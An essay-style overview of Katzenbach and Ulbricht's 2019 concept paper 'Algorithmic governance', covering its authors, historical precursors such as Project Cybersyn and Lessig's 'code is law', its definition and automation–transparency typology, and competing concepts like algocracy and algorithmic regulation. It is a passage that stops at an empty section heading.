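# "Algorithmic governance" by Christian Katzenbach and Lena Ulbricht (2019)

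## The paper, its authors and the debate it entered

*Algorithmic governance* (2019), by Christian Katzenbach and Lena Ulbricht, is an 18-page concept paper about how digital technology orders social life. *Internet Policy Review*, a peer-reviewed open-access journal, published it on 29 November 2019. The term "algorithmic governance" covers social ordering in which computer-based procedures play a central part, such as software that ranks search results, forecasts burglaries for a police force, assigns jobs to drivers or removes posts from a social network. Researchers had mostly studied these cases in separate fields. Katzenbach and Ulbricht argue that the concept brings the fields "into a joint conversation", and the paper is useful mainly as a short introduction to that conversation. They also argue that algorithmic governance is "multiple, contingent and contested", meaning that it takes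 different forms in different places and legal systems, and that interests, power and resistance shape it.

### The authors and their institutes

In 2019 Katzenbach worked at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, in a research programme on the evolving digital society that he headed for a time. He had studied media and communication, philosophy and computer science, and his dissertation dealt with governance, technology and communication. Since September 2021 he has been a professor of media and communication at the University of Bremen, and he remains an associated researcher at HIIG, according to HIIG's staff page, *Christian Katzenbach, Prof. Dr.*

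Ulbricht is a political scientist who wrote her doctorate on education policy in the German federal states. In 2019 she was a research fellow at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center and led a group called "Quantification and Social Regulation", which belonged to both the WZB and the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on the networked society. According to her curriculum vitae, she has been professor of political science at the University of Hildesheim since October 2024, with a focus on politics and digitalisation.

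Katzenbach had previously written about the rules of online communication, and Ulbricht about state security, including a 2018 article on the use of airline passenger records to regulate travellers. The paper's two case studies cover both areas, with one on automated content moderation and the other on predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it.

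Their institutes also have close ties, and the paper came out of a fairly tight circle of researchers in Berlin. HIIG publishes *Internet Policy Review*, which Katzenbach helped to start. The WZB coordinated the consortium of seven partners behind the Weizenbaum Institute, which the German research ministry began to fund in 2017. Jeanette Hofmann, a political scientist, is a founding director of HIIG and heads the WZB group on the politics of digitalisation, where Ulbricht was a postdoctoral fellow from 2015 to 2017. In 2016, Hofmann, Katzenbach and Kirsten Gollatz published an article on what "governance" means in internet governance. "Algorithmic governance" is still Katzenbach and Ulbricht's own scholarly work, not a WZB policy position. The WZB appears on it as Ulbricht's employer.

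### A series for testing fashionable words

The paper was one of five that opened a special section of the journal. In the editorial, *Defining concepts of the digital society*, Katzenbach and Bächle (2019) complained that researchers, companies and policymakers habitually launched catchy terms. They wanted to find out which of these terms help analysis and describe something new. They preferred "middle range theories", which are general enough to connect many findings but close enough to those findings to be useful.

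The first five concepts were algorithmic governance, datafication, filter bubble, platformisation and privacy. The series included criticism of at least one of them. A filter bubble is an enclosure of agreeable information that algorithms supposedly build around each internet user. Axel Bruns, who wrote that entry, found little empirical evidence that such bubbles exist. He also warned that the metaphor distracts scholars from asking why groups read the same information so differently.

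Katzenbach and Bächle wrote that "concepts always bear their own politics". A term, they argued, emphasises some aspects of a thing, hides others, and may even suggest how to regulate it. They conceded that their own selection ranked some ideas above others and that its perspectives were predominantly Western, and they invited replies and counter-positions. The Western focus matters here because algorithmic governance is meant to cover different jurisdictions. Katzenbach and Ulbricht did later address another readership with a Spanish article of the same title, published in a Latin American journal in 2022.

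Katzenbach co-edited the section in which his own paper appeared, so he helped choose the concept, present it in the editorial and defend it in the paper. Editors of special issues often contribute to them, and Katzenbach and Ulbricht's paper went through peer review. But reviewers judge how well a manuscript treats its term, and have much less say over whether the term deserved a place in the series.

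### The basic terms

Much of this literature borrows the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie's definition of algorithms as "encoded procedures for transforming input data into a desired output". The definition covers both a sorting rule that puts the cheapest flight at the top of a list and a machine-learning system that has derived its own rule from millions of past cases. It doesn't specify who desires the output, and most of the political argument starts with that question.

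Governance means coordination among many actors, public and private, as distinct from command by a government. For example, engineers, companies and states all help set the technical standards of the internet, and no single ministry issues them. The word suits digital platforms because a company such as Facebook makes and enforces rules for billions of people without being a state.

Datafication means turning human activity into data that companies and agencies can store, analyse and sell. In their entry on it for the same special section, Ulises Mejias and Nick Couldry compare the large-scale extraction of data to colonial appropriation. Algorithmic governance depends on datafication because software can only rank or score what somebody has recorded.

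Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people, whether or not a human signs them off. A benefits office uses ADM when a program scores applications, even if a clerk approves each result. Algorithmic governance is a broader idea that also includes, for example, a search engine ranking one news site above another, which affects what a whole population reads without deciding anything about a particular person.

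### Earlier ideas of rule by machine

Katzenbach and Bächle write that the idea of technology offering its own mode of governing society is longstanding. Much of it goes back to cybernetics. Mueller recalls in *Control* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined cybernetics as the science of communication and control in animals and machines. The field's central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off, and the new temperature becomes the next measurement. Cybernetics took shape after the Second World War, and its followers put it to very different uses. In *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, Medina (2015) mentions air defence in the United States, studies of the brain in Britain, central economic planning in the Soviet Union and the one-child programme in China.

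Chile made the most ambitious attempt to run part of a government this way. Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 on a promise of democratic socialism. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies, but it had little experience of managing them. Fernando Flores, a young engineer at CORFO, the agency in charge of nationalisation, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. The two assembled a team to build Project Cybersyn.

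Medina describes a daily cycle in which factory managers sent in figures on raw materials, energy and staff attendance over a national telex network. Operations researchers had worked out a range of normal values for each index. Software on a central mainframe flagged abnormal values and forecast how the factory would perform, so that planners at CORFO could step in before a shortage became a crisis. The team also designed an economic simulator for trying out policies and built a futuristic operations room in Santiago. Beer wanted factory managers to keep their autonomy, and in 1972 he proposed that workers, who knew the shop floor best, should draw up the models of their factories and control the system.

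No one knows how well any of this would have worked, because the military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project in its early stages. Medina accepts that parts of her argument are speculative for that reason. She also criticises Beer's plan for the workers, because once their knowledge was in the software, a less friendly government could have used it without them. Cybersyn's measure of worker satisfaction also seems flawed. It was the percentage of workers who turned up on a given day, but people go to work for many reasons, including fear of losing their wages. A planner who trusted that index could have mistaken unhappy workers for contented ones.

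This debate dwindled after Cybersyn. The Institute of Network Cultures' *interview with Anna Verena Nosthoff* (2026) gives one explanation. While cybernetics had its own journals and conferences, critics could argue with its principles. From the mid-1970s, as computers became personal, those principles were no longer visible, and critics could address only the technology's effects.

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig brought the principles back in another form. In his 1999 column *The Code Is the Law*, he argued that the architecture of cyberspace matters as much as legislation for people's liberties online. His best example is the cookie, a small file that a website leaves on a visitor's computer. Netscape added cookies to its browser in 1995, which made it easier to track people across visits. No parliament had voted on the change, and hardly anyone noticed it. Internet users protested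 loudly when Intel announced in early 1999 that its Pentium III chip would carry a digital identity number, and Lessig counted the protest as progress.

The general theory behind the slogan is that law, social norms, markets and architecture all regulate behaviour. Architecture, which Lessig (2000) adds in *Cyberspace's Constitution*, means the built features of a space that embed values and shape life in it. In a magazine essay of the same year, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) warned that people who understand liberty only as freedom from government will overlook architecture altogether.

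Beer's Cybersyn needed a target, a measurement and a correction, whereas code in Lessig's sense can regulate without feedback, because a program permits some actions and makes others impossible. Taken literally, "code is law" makes software sound more final than it is. Users fought the design of the Pentium III, which is evidence against the literal reading. Katzenbach had already worked on this problem in a 2013 chapter, which HIIG lists with the subtitle "From 'Code is Law' to Governance Constellations". A constellation can include laws, habits and business interests as well as code.

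In 2013, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly revived the idea of feedback when he argued for what he called "algorithmic regulation". Medina describes O'Reilly's proposal in four steps. Policymakers choose an outcome, then measure in real time whether it is coming about. Algorithms process the new data and adjust what the government does, and somebody periodically checks whether the algorithms perform as expected. O'Reilly expected this kind of government to be more efficient and adaptive, and thought it could be a model for improving law. The legal scholar Karen Yeung later defined the phrase "algorithmic regulation" more precisely.

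Medina then compares the four steps with Cybersyn, and they fit fairly well. Chile's government had a clear aim, which was to raise industrial production. It measured output as close to real time as telex machines allowed, and its software raised alarms so that officials and managers could respond. Only the periodic check is missing, because the coup happened before there could be one. The critic Evgeny Morozov made the same comparison in a 2014 *New Yorker* essay, which the P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation* quotes. In his example, a city doesn't need to forbid taxi drivers to leave sandwich wrappers on the back seat if passengers can punish them with a one-star rating. He thought this was far from Beer's socialism, though it rests on the same cybernetic principle.

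The comparison shows a weakness in O'Reilly's scheme. A socialist planning agency used the same loop that a taxi app could use, so the loop does not determine whose purposes it serves. That depends on the first step, choosing the outcome, which O'Reilly takes as given even though it is what people usually fight about in politics. Medina draws similar lessons from Chile. She asks for privacy protection and for algorithms that outsiders can inspect, and she wants designers to think about institutions and people as well as the machinery.

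Also in 2013, the journal that would later publish Katzenbach and Ulbricht ran a short article by Francesca Musiani, *Governance by algorithms*, which they cite. Musiani was reporting on a conference held at New York University that May under a deliberately ambiguous title, "Governing Algorithms". It could refer to governance *of* algorithms, meaning the rules that institutions impose on them, or to governance *by* algorithms, meaning their use to steer people. Two of her section headings already use the phrase "algorithmic governance".

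Musiani's examples are web search and online shopping. Google's ranking combined several measures, including how many other pages cite a page, how many people visit it and how fast a topic is spreading. Because the citations come from people who link to one another, she describes the resulting order as a joint product of users and software. Amazon's system related each item a customer had bought to similar items and merged these into a list of recommendations, rather than looking for customers with similar tastes. In both cases she sees a double automation, in which software analyses the data and the results then drive decisions automatically. That raises the question of who is in control and who answers for the outcome.

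Musiani also cites Gillespie's list of the ways politics enters publicly important algorithms. The list includes the choice of what to index, the criteria of relevance, the technical appearance that makes a ranking look impartial, and the way users change their behaviour to suit the system. Musiani's article is only suggestive, since it doesn't measure how far a ranking changes what people read or buy, and the companies kept the details of both systems secret.

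In practice the two kinds of governance overlap. European law lets people ask a search engine to remove certain results about them, which is known as the right to be forgotten. This governance of algorithms changes governance by algorithms, because it alters the results that other users see. Latzer and Just (2020), in *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet*, distinguish studies of the algorithm itself, which try to expose its workings through reverse engineering, experiments or code audits, from studies of whole applications in their social setting. Katzenbach and Ulbricht take the second approach, since they are interested in jurisdictions, power and resistance.

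## What Katzenbach and Ulbricht argue

Katzenbach and Ulbricht define algorithmic governance as a kind of social ordering in which several parties coordinate under rules and part of the work falls to "particularly complex" epistemic procedures that run on computers. Epistemic procedures are ways of producing knowledge, such as forecasts and scores. Gritsenko, Markham and colleagues (2022) quote this definition in *Algorithms, contexts, governance* and call the concept arguably the broadest one for the power of algorithms.

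### The definition

Social ordering covers the processes, intended or not, that make people's behaviour and relations regular and predictable. For example, a navigation app orders traffic when it sends thousands of drivers down a quiet street, even if nobody at the company chose that street.

The clause on coordination requires more than one party. It covers a ride-hailing app, because the company, drivers, passengers and the city's licensing office all have to adjust to one another, but not a program that sorts one person's holiday photographs. Coordination here can include command. Gritsenko and Wood (2020), in *Algorithmic governance: A modes of governance approach*, examine algorithms in hierarchical governance, self-governance and co-governance, using speeding, disinformation and social sharing as examples. They argue that algorithms move power to the design stage, where designers decide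 in advance which choices people will have, and that the governing parties then need less commitment to make the arrangement work.

"Coordination" may still suggest too much agreement. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, point out that rule-makers often impose these systems unilaterally. They also summarise a study of the Uber app by Florian Eyert, Florian Irgmaier and Ulbricht, which found that drivers could hardly disobey, because the app measured their compliance closely and could exclude them from the platform. The clause better describes how many parties a system involves than how freely they agreed.

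Governance requires rules, so a one-off act, such as an official opening a single file out of curiosity, doesn't count. An agency that checks every claimant with more than three changes of address is following a rule, whether that rule is in a statute, an office manual or a line of code. Machine learning is harder to classify because a trained model applies the same calculation to every file, as a rule would, but nobody wrote the rule and often nobody can state it. The definition has to include such models, or it would exclude many of the systems people argue about.

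The clause on epistemic procedures narrows the concept most. It excludes much of what Lessig called architecture, such as speed bumps, which slow every car without producing knowledge about any driver. Algorithmic governance requires a computer to produce knowledge, for example about which claims resemble past frauds.

It is unclear how complex the procedure must be. A speed camera compares one number with another, which isn't "particularly complex" by ordinary standards. Yet Gritsenko and Wood include speeding among their cases, and *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* uses automatic speeding fines to illustrate full delegation to software. Gritsenko and colleagues effectively drop the complexity requirement by using the term "algorithmic governance" whenever algorithmic systems intervene in social ordering. Their definition is easier to apply, but it includes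 almost any office software that affects how people deal with each other.

### Why "governance" and not "regulation"

The definition differs from Karen Yeung's concept of algorithmic regulation mainly because it doesn't mention purpose. Yeung's concept requires an intentional attempt to reach a goal set beforehand, while "governance" and "social ordering" can also cover effects that nobody planned. Ulbricht had already used the term "social ordering" in a 2018 paper with Eyert and Irgmaier, "Algorithmic social ordering", which Katzenbach and Ulbricht cite.

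Two cases in Ulbricht and Yeung's review show why the wider term is useful. Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede studied how airline passenger records and bank-transfer data are used for security, and found that the goal of "securing" was often vague and changed over time. Fleur Johns and Caroline Compton studied Haze Gazer and CycloMon, two United Nations tools that map haze pollution and cyclones. These tools neither decide nor recommend anything, so they fall outside Yeung's original concept. But they still shape which risks officials see, and Katzenbach and Ulbricht's definition can plausibly include them.

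The drawback of the wider term, "governance", is that it includes unintended effects, which can't be judged against a goal and for which it is harder to say who should answer. If a regulator sets out to reduce fraud, by contrast, critics can check whether fraud fell and at whose expense. Ulbricht and Yeung find substantial overlap between "governance" and "regulation", and think that authors often choose between them out of disciplinary habit rather than principle. Ulbricht herself used "governance" in 2019 and "regulation" in 2021.

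### A typology and a worked example

The typology associated with the paper crosses the degree of automation with the degree of transparency. Its four labels make most sense in this arrangement:

| | High transparency | Low transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides** | Autonomy-friendly | Trust-based |
| **Software decides** | Licensed | Out-of-control |

In an invented example, a city's benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 are fraudulent. It buys a tool that compares each claim with past cases and scores it from 0 to 100. The tool scores 500 claims above 80. Of these, 150 are fraudulent and 350 are honest. The tool and its error rate stay the same in all four versions of the example below.

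In the autonomy-friendly version, the caseworker and the claimant both see the score and the reasons for it, such as an unusually high rent and two recent changes of bank account. The office also publishes the tool's error rate. The caseworker makes the decision, and a claimant who changed banks after a divorce can explain this before her money is affected.

The trust-based version still has a caseworker, but the caseworker sees only the number 87 and not the reasons for it, because the vendor treats its method as a trade secret. The claimant doesn't know that a score exists. The outcome depends on whether the vendor built a decent model and whether the caseworker is willing to doubt it.

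In the licensed version, a score above 80 stops the payment with no human involved. The office has published this rule, and an outside body has tested the tool. In effect, the public has allowed the tool to act on known terms. All 350 honest claimants lose their payments for a while, but they, like every other claimant, get the reasons and can appeal.

The out-of-control version also stops payments automatically, and the claimant learns only that her case is "under review". Nobody outside the vendor can explain the result. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that a similar combination of heavy automation, central control and little transparency is already visible in welfare decisions, predictive policing and immigration processing.

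The typology is useful here because it distinguishes four versions of the tool that people debating its accuracy would treat as identical. An honest claimant would much prefer the autonomy-friendly one.

### Do two axes suffice?

Automation is hard to place on a single scale. *Robodeport or surveillance fantasy?*, a study of visa cancellation in Australia, distinguishes electronic data sharing between agencies, automatic matching of records and algorithmic decision-making. A benefits office could automate the first two completely and leave every decision to a caseworker. Bellanova and de Goede add the risk flag, which lies between a recommendation and an automatic penalty. A flagged traveller faces extra questions from a human officer, which is not a formal punishment but causes inconvenience and anxiety. If a flag in the benefits office delayed payment by three weeks while a caseworker considered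 the claim, the software would have caused the delay even though a person made the decision.

The human decision-maker can also be a formality. In *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts*, full delegation means that the software's output triggers the action and people cannot intervene in real time. A caseworker who must clear 200 flags a day can intervene, so her office would not count as fully delegating. But she may approve nearly everything, and *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* warns about oversight that is "nominal rather than substantive". Counting how often caseworkers depart from the score would be more informative than asking whether they can.

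A more serious problem with transparency is that it depends on who is looking. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) draws on work by Li and Goel and by Lu. Li and Goel use "auditability" for the ability of third parties to probe a system and identify its risks, while Lu wants disclosure to fit what each group needs to know. An auditor of the fraud tool needs its code, its test data and its error rates for different groups of claimants, whereas a claimant needs the reason for her own result and the deadline for an appeal. If an office gave the auditor everything and the claimant nothing, its tool would count as licensed for the auditor but out-of-control for the claimant.

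Disclosure may not help even the auditor. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes six forms of opacity in AI governance and argues that disclosure cannot remove all of them. Under voluntary commitments, for instance, a company controls every part of its own oversight. A fraud-tool vendor that designed its own test, graded it and published the grade would look transparent, but outsiders would have no independent way to judge the result.

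The grid also omits the stakes. A video site's recommendations and an automatic benefit stop can both be opaque and automated, but a viewer can close the site, while a claimant may be unable to pay the rent. Katzenbach and Ulbricht could reply that the cells are ideal types, deliberately simplified so that researchers can compare systems and see when one moves from one cell to another. They could also tell users to apply the grid separately for each audience. These replies are a reasonable defence of the typology as a way to sort systems, but anyone who wants to know whether a system is acceptable would still need to ask how much harm a mistake would do and whether the affected person could undo it.

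### The sectors

Katzenbach and Ulbricht survey algorithmic governance in the public sector, labour management and digital communication. Katzenbach and Bächle attribute its growth across such areas to datafication, greater computing power, better algorithms, general digitalisation and the appeal of solutions that seem efficient and cheap. These solutions may be less efficient or more expensive than they seem, particularly in the public sector.

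Supporters of automated public services expect quicker, more personal service and fairer recommendations. Critics point to the effects on the people who receive these services. Ulbricht and Yeung cite the 2019 report by Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, who found that digital welfare tools coincided with harsher sanctions and fewer beneficiaries. They also describe the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic, which governments adopted eagerly but which limited infection far less than their proponents had expected. Lisa Reutter's research in Norway, which Gritsenko and colleagues introduce, helps to explain such disappointments. She followed public-sector teams for two years as they tried to introduce data-driven systems, and found a mismatch between their ambitions and what they could implement.

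In labour management, software assigns tasks, measures performance and can remove a worker from the platform. Evidence on how completely it controls people is mixed, even for a single company. Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht describe Uber drivers with little room for discretion or everyday resistance, but Krishnan Vasudevan and Ngai Keung Chan interviewed and observed drivers who tricked the app or gamed its incentives. Both accounts can be true if the resistance is small, since a driver may win a better fare without gaining any say over how the app sets fares. Law may change more than this resistance does. *How to break free from the "tool" dilemma?* notes that the EU's AI Act and Platform Work Directive have begun to set clearer requirements for transparency and human oversight in such management.

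Digital communication covers the ranking, recommendation and removal of content. Noemi Festic's study of users, which Ulbricht and Yeung discuss, found that people don't follow algorithmic recommendations blindly. But only the few who were aware of the risks had developed ways of coping with them. According to Ulbricht and Yeung, the most developed proposals for formal regulation concern online speech.

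Discussing these sectors together makes it easier to see that a driver's rating and a claimant's risk score work in similar ways, but it can also hide a difference in power. Drivers can leave an app, though with some loss, while benefit claimants cannot apply to another state. Ulbricht and Yeung leave open whether experience from private companies applies to public authorities, which have a monopoly on legitimate coercion and must meet higher standards of legitimacy.

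### The recurring controversies

The same disputes come up in every sector, which Katzenbach and Ulbricht treat as a reason to study the sectors together. The first dispute is about datafication and surveillance. Public services need data, and people without internet access can lose out on those services. But James, Hynes and colleagues (2023), in *From access and transparency to refusal*, argue that giving people access to the internet can also give others access to their data. Their example is LinkNYC, a network of kiosks that replaced New York's payphones and was supposed to bring free wi-fi to poorer neighbourhoods. Green, a critic they cite, claims that the real goal was to collect and sell data about the users. Whatever the planners intended, people with no other internet connection were the least free to refuse the terms.

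The case for algorithms is that human officials are also inconsistent and prejudiced, and that software promises faster and more objective decisions. Gritsenko and colleagues cite research by Virginia Eubanks and Kate Crawford on how small biases in training data grow into major flaws. Better data can only partly fix this. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, whom James and colleagues quote, questions the value of making people "more accurately identifiable" within unjust social relations. For example, if the benefits office investigates only poor districts, it will miss wealthy fraudsters even if its fraud scores are perfectly accurate.

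Agency is about who can act and who has to answer for the result. Katzenbach and Bächle complain that people wrongly attribute intention and free will to machine-learning systems, which can draw attention away from the people who build and use them. Responsibility is also diluted when many organisations contribute. Johns and Compton found this in the UN's mapping tools, which combine commercial, scientific and humanitarian data, each with its own norms.

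James and colleagues doubt that transparency is the right remedy. They argue that people who call for transparency tend to see the technology as the source of harm and can leave the inequality around it untouched. A claimant might fully understand her fraud score and still be unable to do anything about it. They prefer "refusal", which includes asking whether a public body should use the system at all. Their argument about the limits of disclosure is persuasive, but refusal also requires information, because opponents of a secret fraud tool would first have to learn that it exists.

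The last dispute is over depoliticisation, the presentation of a political choice as a technical matter. The fraud tool's threshold is such a choice. If the office lowers it from 80 to 60, the tool flags 1,200 claims, 180 fraudulent and 1,020 honest. The office catches 30 more frauds but puts 670 more honest people under suspicion. No calculation can settle whether that is a good trade, but a software manual would present the threshold as a technical setting. Bellanova and de Goede found something similar in counter-terrorism finance, where privacy and accountability had largely become matters of data security, and formal redress procedures offered little practical help.

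Algorithms can also become more political over time. Ulbricht and Yeung observe that in 2016 many people thought voluntary self-regulation by technology companies was adequate, but that by 2021 a consensus was emerging for independent external regulation.

### Against technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt to the results. The phrase "algorithmic governance" encourages this view because it can suggest that algorithms do the governing. According to Katzenbach and Bächle, the paper avoids the term's deterministic tendencies while taking the growing influence of algorithmic systems seriously. The opposite view, social constructivism, explains technology by the people and institutions that make and use it. *Social and Ethical Implications of Digital Crisis Technologies* connects the two views to competing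 ideas of what an algorithm is. If an algorithm is seen as just a set of steps, correct code seems enough to produce the desired effect, and side effects are overlooked.

Katzenbach and Ulbricht argue instead that algorithmic governance is "multiple, contingent and contested". The four versions of the fraud tool illustrate multiplicity, since one model can support quite different ways of treating claimants. Gritsenko and colleagues illustrate contingency with the Ubenwa health app, which is meant to detect birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen, in newborn babies. A team in Canada developed it with data from Mexican babies and tested it in Nigeria. Anu Masso, Martha Chukwu and Stefano Calzati found in interviews that the assumption that one tool would work everywhere created tensions once the app reached a local setting. Uber's drivers are evidence of contestation, though on a modest scale.

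One weakness of the thesis is that almost any case study will confirm it. Few researchers would deny that context matters, and Gritsenko and colleagues say that the difficult part is showing how. The thesis would be undermined if algorithms had the same effects everywhere, regardless of the law or who resisted. Gritsenko and Wood come closest to finding this, since they see power move towards the designers in each of their three modes of governance. The thesis can accommodate this tendency because someone still chooses the designers and their instructions. But the tendency limits how much contestation can achieve, because once a design is in place, people who object to it have to challenge choices that others have already made.

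## Other accounts of rule by algorithm, and how scholars have used the paper

Katzenbach and Ulbricht chose a broad concept, and other writers have good reasons to prefer narrower ones. For example, a lawyer needs a decision that somebody can appeal, while a political philosopher may care more about whether citizens can understand what the state is doing to them.

### Automated decisions about a person

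Lawyers tend to start from a single decision about one person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

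The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a caseworker who signs whatever the fraud software suggests has formally made the decision. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA refused to disclose how it weighted the data, saying the method was a trade secret, and maintained that it only supplied a score and that the lender decided. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, and the lender would have to explain a calculation it had never seen.

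The main attraction of this view is that it gives an injured person someone to complain about and something to ask for. Emre Bayamlıoğlu, whose article Ulbricht and Yeung review, treats the right to contest as the core of the GDPR's Article 22. Nobody can contest a decision without knowing its grounds, so he derives transparency duties from that right and avoids the long dispute over whether the GDPR contains a "right to explanation".

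Other contributors to the same special issue are less confident. Reuben Binns warns that putting a human in the loop doesn't by itself secure justice for the individual. Raphaël Gellert argues that data protection law is about controlling existing data, whereas machine learning creates new knowledge from it. Eleni Kosta points out that the European Court of Human Rights generally expects an identifiable victim, and people under secret algorithmic surveillance can't easily show that they are one. Ulbricht and Yeung add that individual claims may fail to protect collective goods from the cumulative effect of many systems.

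### Algocracy

The sociologist A. Aneesh developed his account from a study of programmers in India who worked for the American software industry. According to Gritsenko and Wood, he found that programming code did more than any managerial hierarchy to organise these scattered workers. He called this arrangement "algocracy", in which algorithms structure and constrain what people do, as prices do in a market and laws and regulations do in a bureaucracy.

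Aneesh argued that algocracy is more than bureaucracy in software form. A clerk can break a written rule and take the consequences, but an online form that requires a date of birth can't be submitted without one. Most organisations use both kinds of control, along with prices.

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, asks whether such systems can be legitimate when public authorities use them. He concentrates on "opacity", meaning that people cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision, and sets aside "hiddenness", his term for the worry about secret data collection. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good results make a decision legitimate, and some people know better than others how to get them, those people would seem to be the ones who should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion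 because a government that coerces people owes them reasons they can understand, and experts may be unable to give such reasons.

Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts. His argument has two premises:

- Legitimate public procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
- Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both participation and comprehension.

This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy, even if the systems produce better results than officials would. Danaher illustrates the process with Amazon's "chaotic storage". Traditional warehouses keep similar goods together, but Amazon's software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. This wastes less space, but workers need the software to plot a route to any item, even though they know the system's purpose. Danaher fears that public administration could become dependent in the same way as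 it gradually adopts useful systems.

Danaher rejects the reply that citizens need only a rough understanding, such as knowing that a program picks out likely tax evaders. He argues that the state cannot treat citizens as moral equals if they cannot examine the factors that count against them. He also does not expect more understandable software to solve the problem, because companies and agencies have strong interests in secrecy, machine-learning systems derive rules that their own programmers may struggle to explain, and each new program joins a tangle of older ones. Even if a few programmers did understand everything, citizens would then face an epistocracy of programmers.

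Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should dismantle these systems. Algorithms can find tax evasion that an understaffed revenue office would miss. He also takes seriously Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from biased officials, though he notes that programmers can build the same biases into code. He doubts that any single remedy, including human review, would preserve both the benefits and public participation, but allows that several together might.

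This argument is vague about how much comprehension it requires. Danaher wants more than a general rationale but less than an extremely detailed account, and many levels of understanding fall between the two. Few taxpayers could explain the tax code either. He could fairly reply that accountants and judges can explain it and that voters can have it changed. But then legitimacy depends more on institutions for explanation and challenge than on what each citizen understands, and governments can build such institutions around software too.

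### Algorithmic regulation

Karen Yeung's 2017 concept of algorithmic regulation covers sustained, intentional attempts to use algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk. She builds on Julia Black's work, in which regulation has three functions: setting a standard, gathering information about what people do, and intervening when they depart from the standard. These functions form the cybernetic loop that O'Reilly promoted a few years earlier, but Yeung uses it to examine algorithmic regulation critically.

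Each function can take two forms, according to The Living Library's *Algorithmic regulation: a critical interrogation*, which reprints part of Yeung's abstract. Standards can be fixed or adaptive, monitoring can rely on historic data or on predictions from inferred data, and the system can act automatically or make a recommendation. That gives eight combinations. A system that stops benefit payments whenever a claimant's recorded income passes a legal limit uses a fixed standard and historic data, and acts automatically. One that predicts fraud, adjusts its threshold every month and sends the results to a caseworker differs on all three counts, although both could be called benefits algorithms.

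In their 2021 review, Ulbricht and Yeung count the requirement of intention among the main strengths of algorithmic regulation as a concept. They also prefer "regulation" because "governance" reminds many readers of the privatisations of the 1980s, when reformers wanted governments to direct services and others to deliver them. In their view, algorithmic systems often carry out the work as well as direct it.

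Ulbricht and Yeung are fairly frank about the concept's limits, even though Yeung invented it and the two of them edited the articles under review. Besides the problem of vague goals, they note that Yeung had never specified what counts as a "decision" and had taken the data largely for granted. They compare the process to a factory, where the concept covers what happens on the factory floor but largely leaves out how the raw materials got there. The concept also starts from the designers' point of view, so researchers need other methods to learn how people experience a system. They call the original version a "skeleton" that other theories have to flesh out.

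Ulbricht had already attempted this with Florian Eyert and Florian Irgmaier. They renamed Yeung's functions "representation", "direction" and "intervention", and divided each one further so that researchers could compare cases. "Representation" is a better term than "information-gathering" because a driver's star rating, for example, describes the driver in a particular way and leaves a good deal out.

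### Rules set in advance

Gritsenko and Wood study what happens to existing ways of governing when somebody adds an algorithm. They sort these ways by when the parties settle the rules and by how much time and effort they have to keep investing:

| | Medium or high commitment | Low commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules set in advance** | Hierarchical governance | Design-based governance |
| **Rules emerge through interaction** | Co-governance | Self-governance |

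Design-based governance changes people's options without giving them an order. The classic case is the speed bump. Gritsenko and Wood argue that algorithms make the other three modes of governance more design-based.

Gritsenko and Wood use speeding as their example of hierarchy. Police officers on the road have considerable discretion in dealing with a driver, and the violations they bring go through the courts. In Britain and Cyprus, automated systems that read number plates remove most of that discretion. They send a fine to the registered keeper, and a court becomes involved only if the motorist contests it. Gritsenko and Wood compare the notice to a company's invoice.

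Their example of self-governance is the handling of disinformation. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American body founded in 1909, has a code of ethics with no legal force, so journalists are supposed to expose one another's misconduct. Facebook and Twitter also used to deal with complaints case by case, after publication. Around 2015 they began to build rules into their software so that it could filter posts or attach warnings without waiting for a complaint.

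Their example of co-governance is social sharing, such as giving a colleague a lift or putting up a friend, which traditionally depends on trust and returned favours. Uber replaces these with a price, a star rating and a cancellation fee.

The changes are uneven. Traffic law already had rules set in advance, so automation mainly reduces the effort of enforcing them. The media companies had never put much continuing effort into stopping disinformation together, so the main change there is when they apply the rules. Sharing changes in both effort and timing, and Gritsenko and Wood consider it the most radical transformation of the three. This is surprising because people often associate digital technology with looser and more cooperative networks.

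The best evidence for Gritsenko and Wood's account is that such different activities move in the same direction. But they picked the cases intuitively, as paradigms of each mode, so the cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. Their comparison of Uber with Freegle, a network for passing on unwanted goods, and MamaBake, a meal-sharing group, comes closest to a control. Freegle and MamaBake don't use algorithms to match people, and their members still deal with each other directly. This suggests that matching software, and not the internet in general, displaces cooperation. The business model could also explain the difference, though, because people give things away on Freegle and sell rides on Uber.

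### Where they part from Katzenbach and Ulbricht

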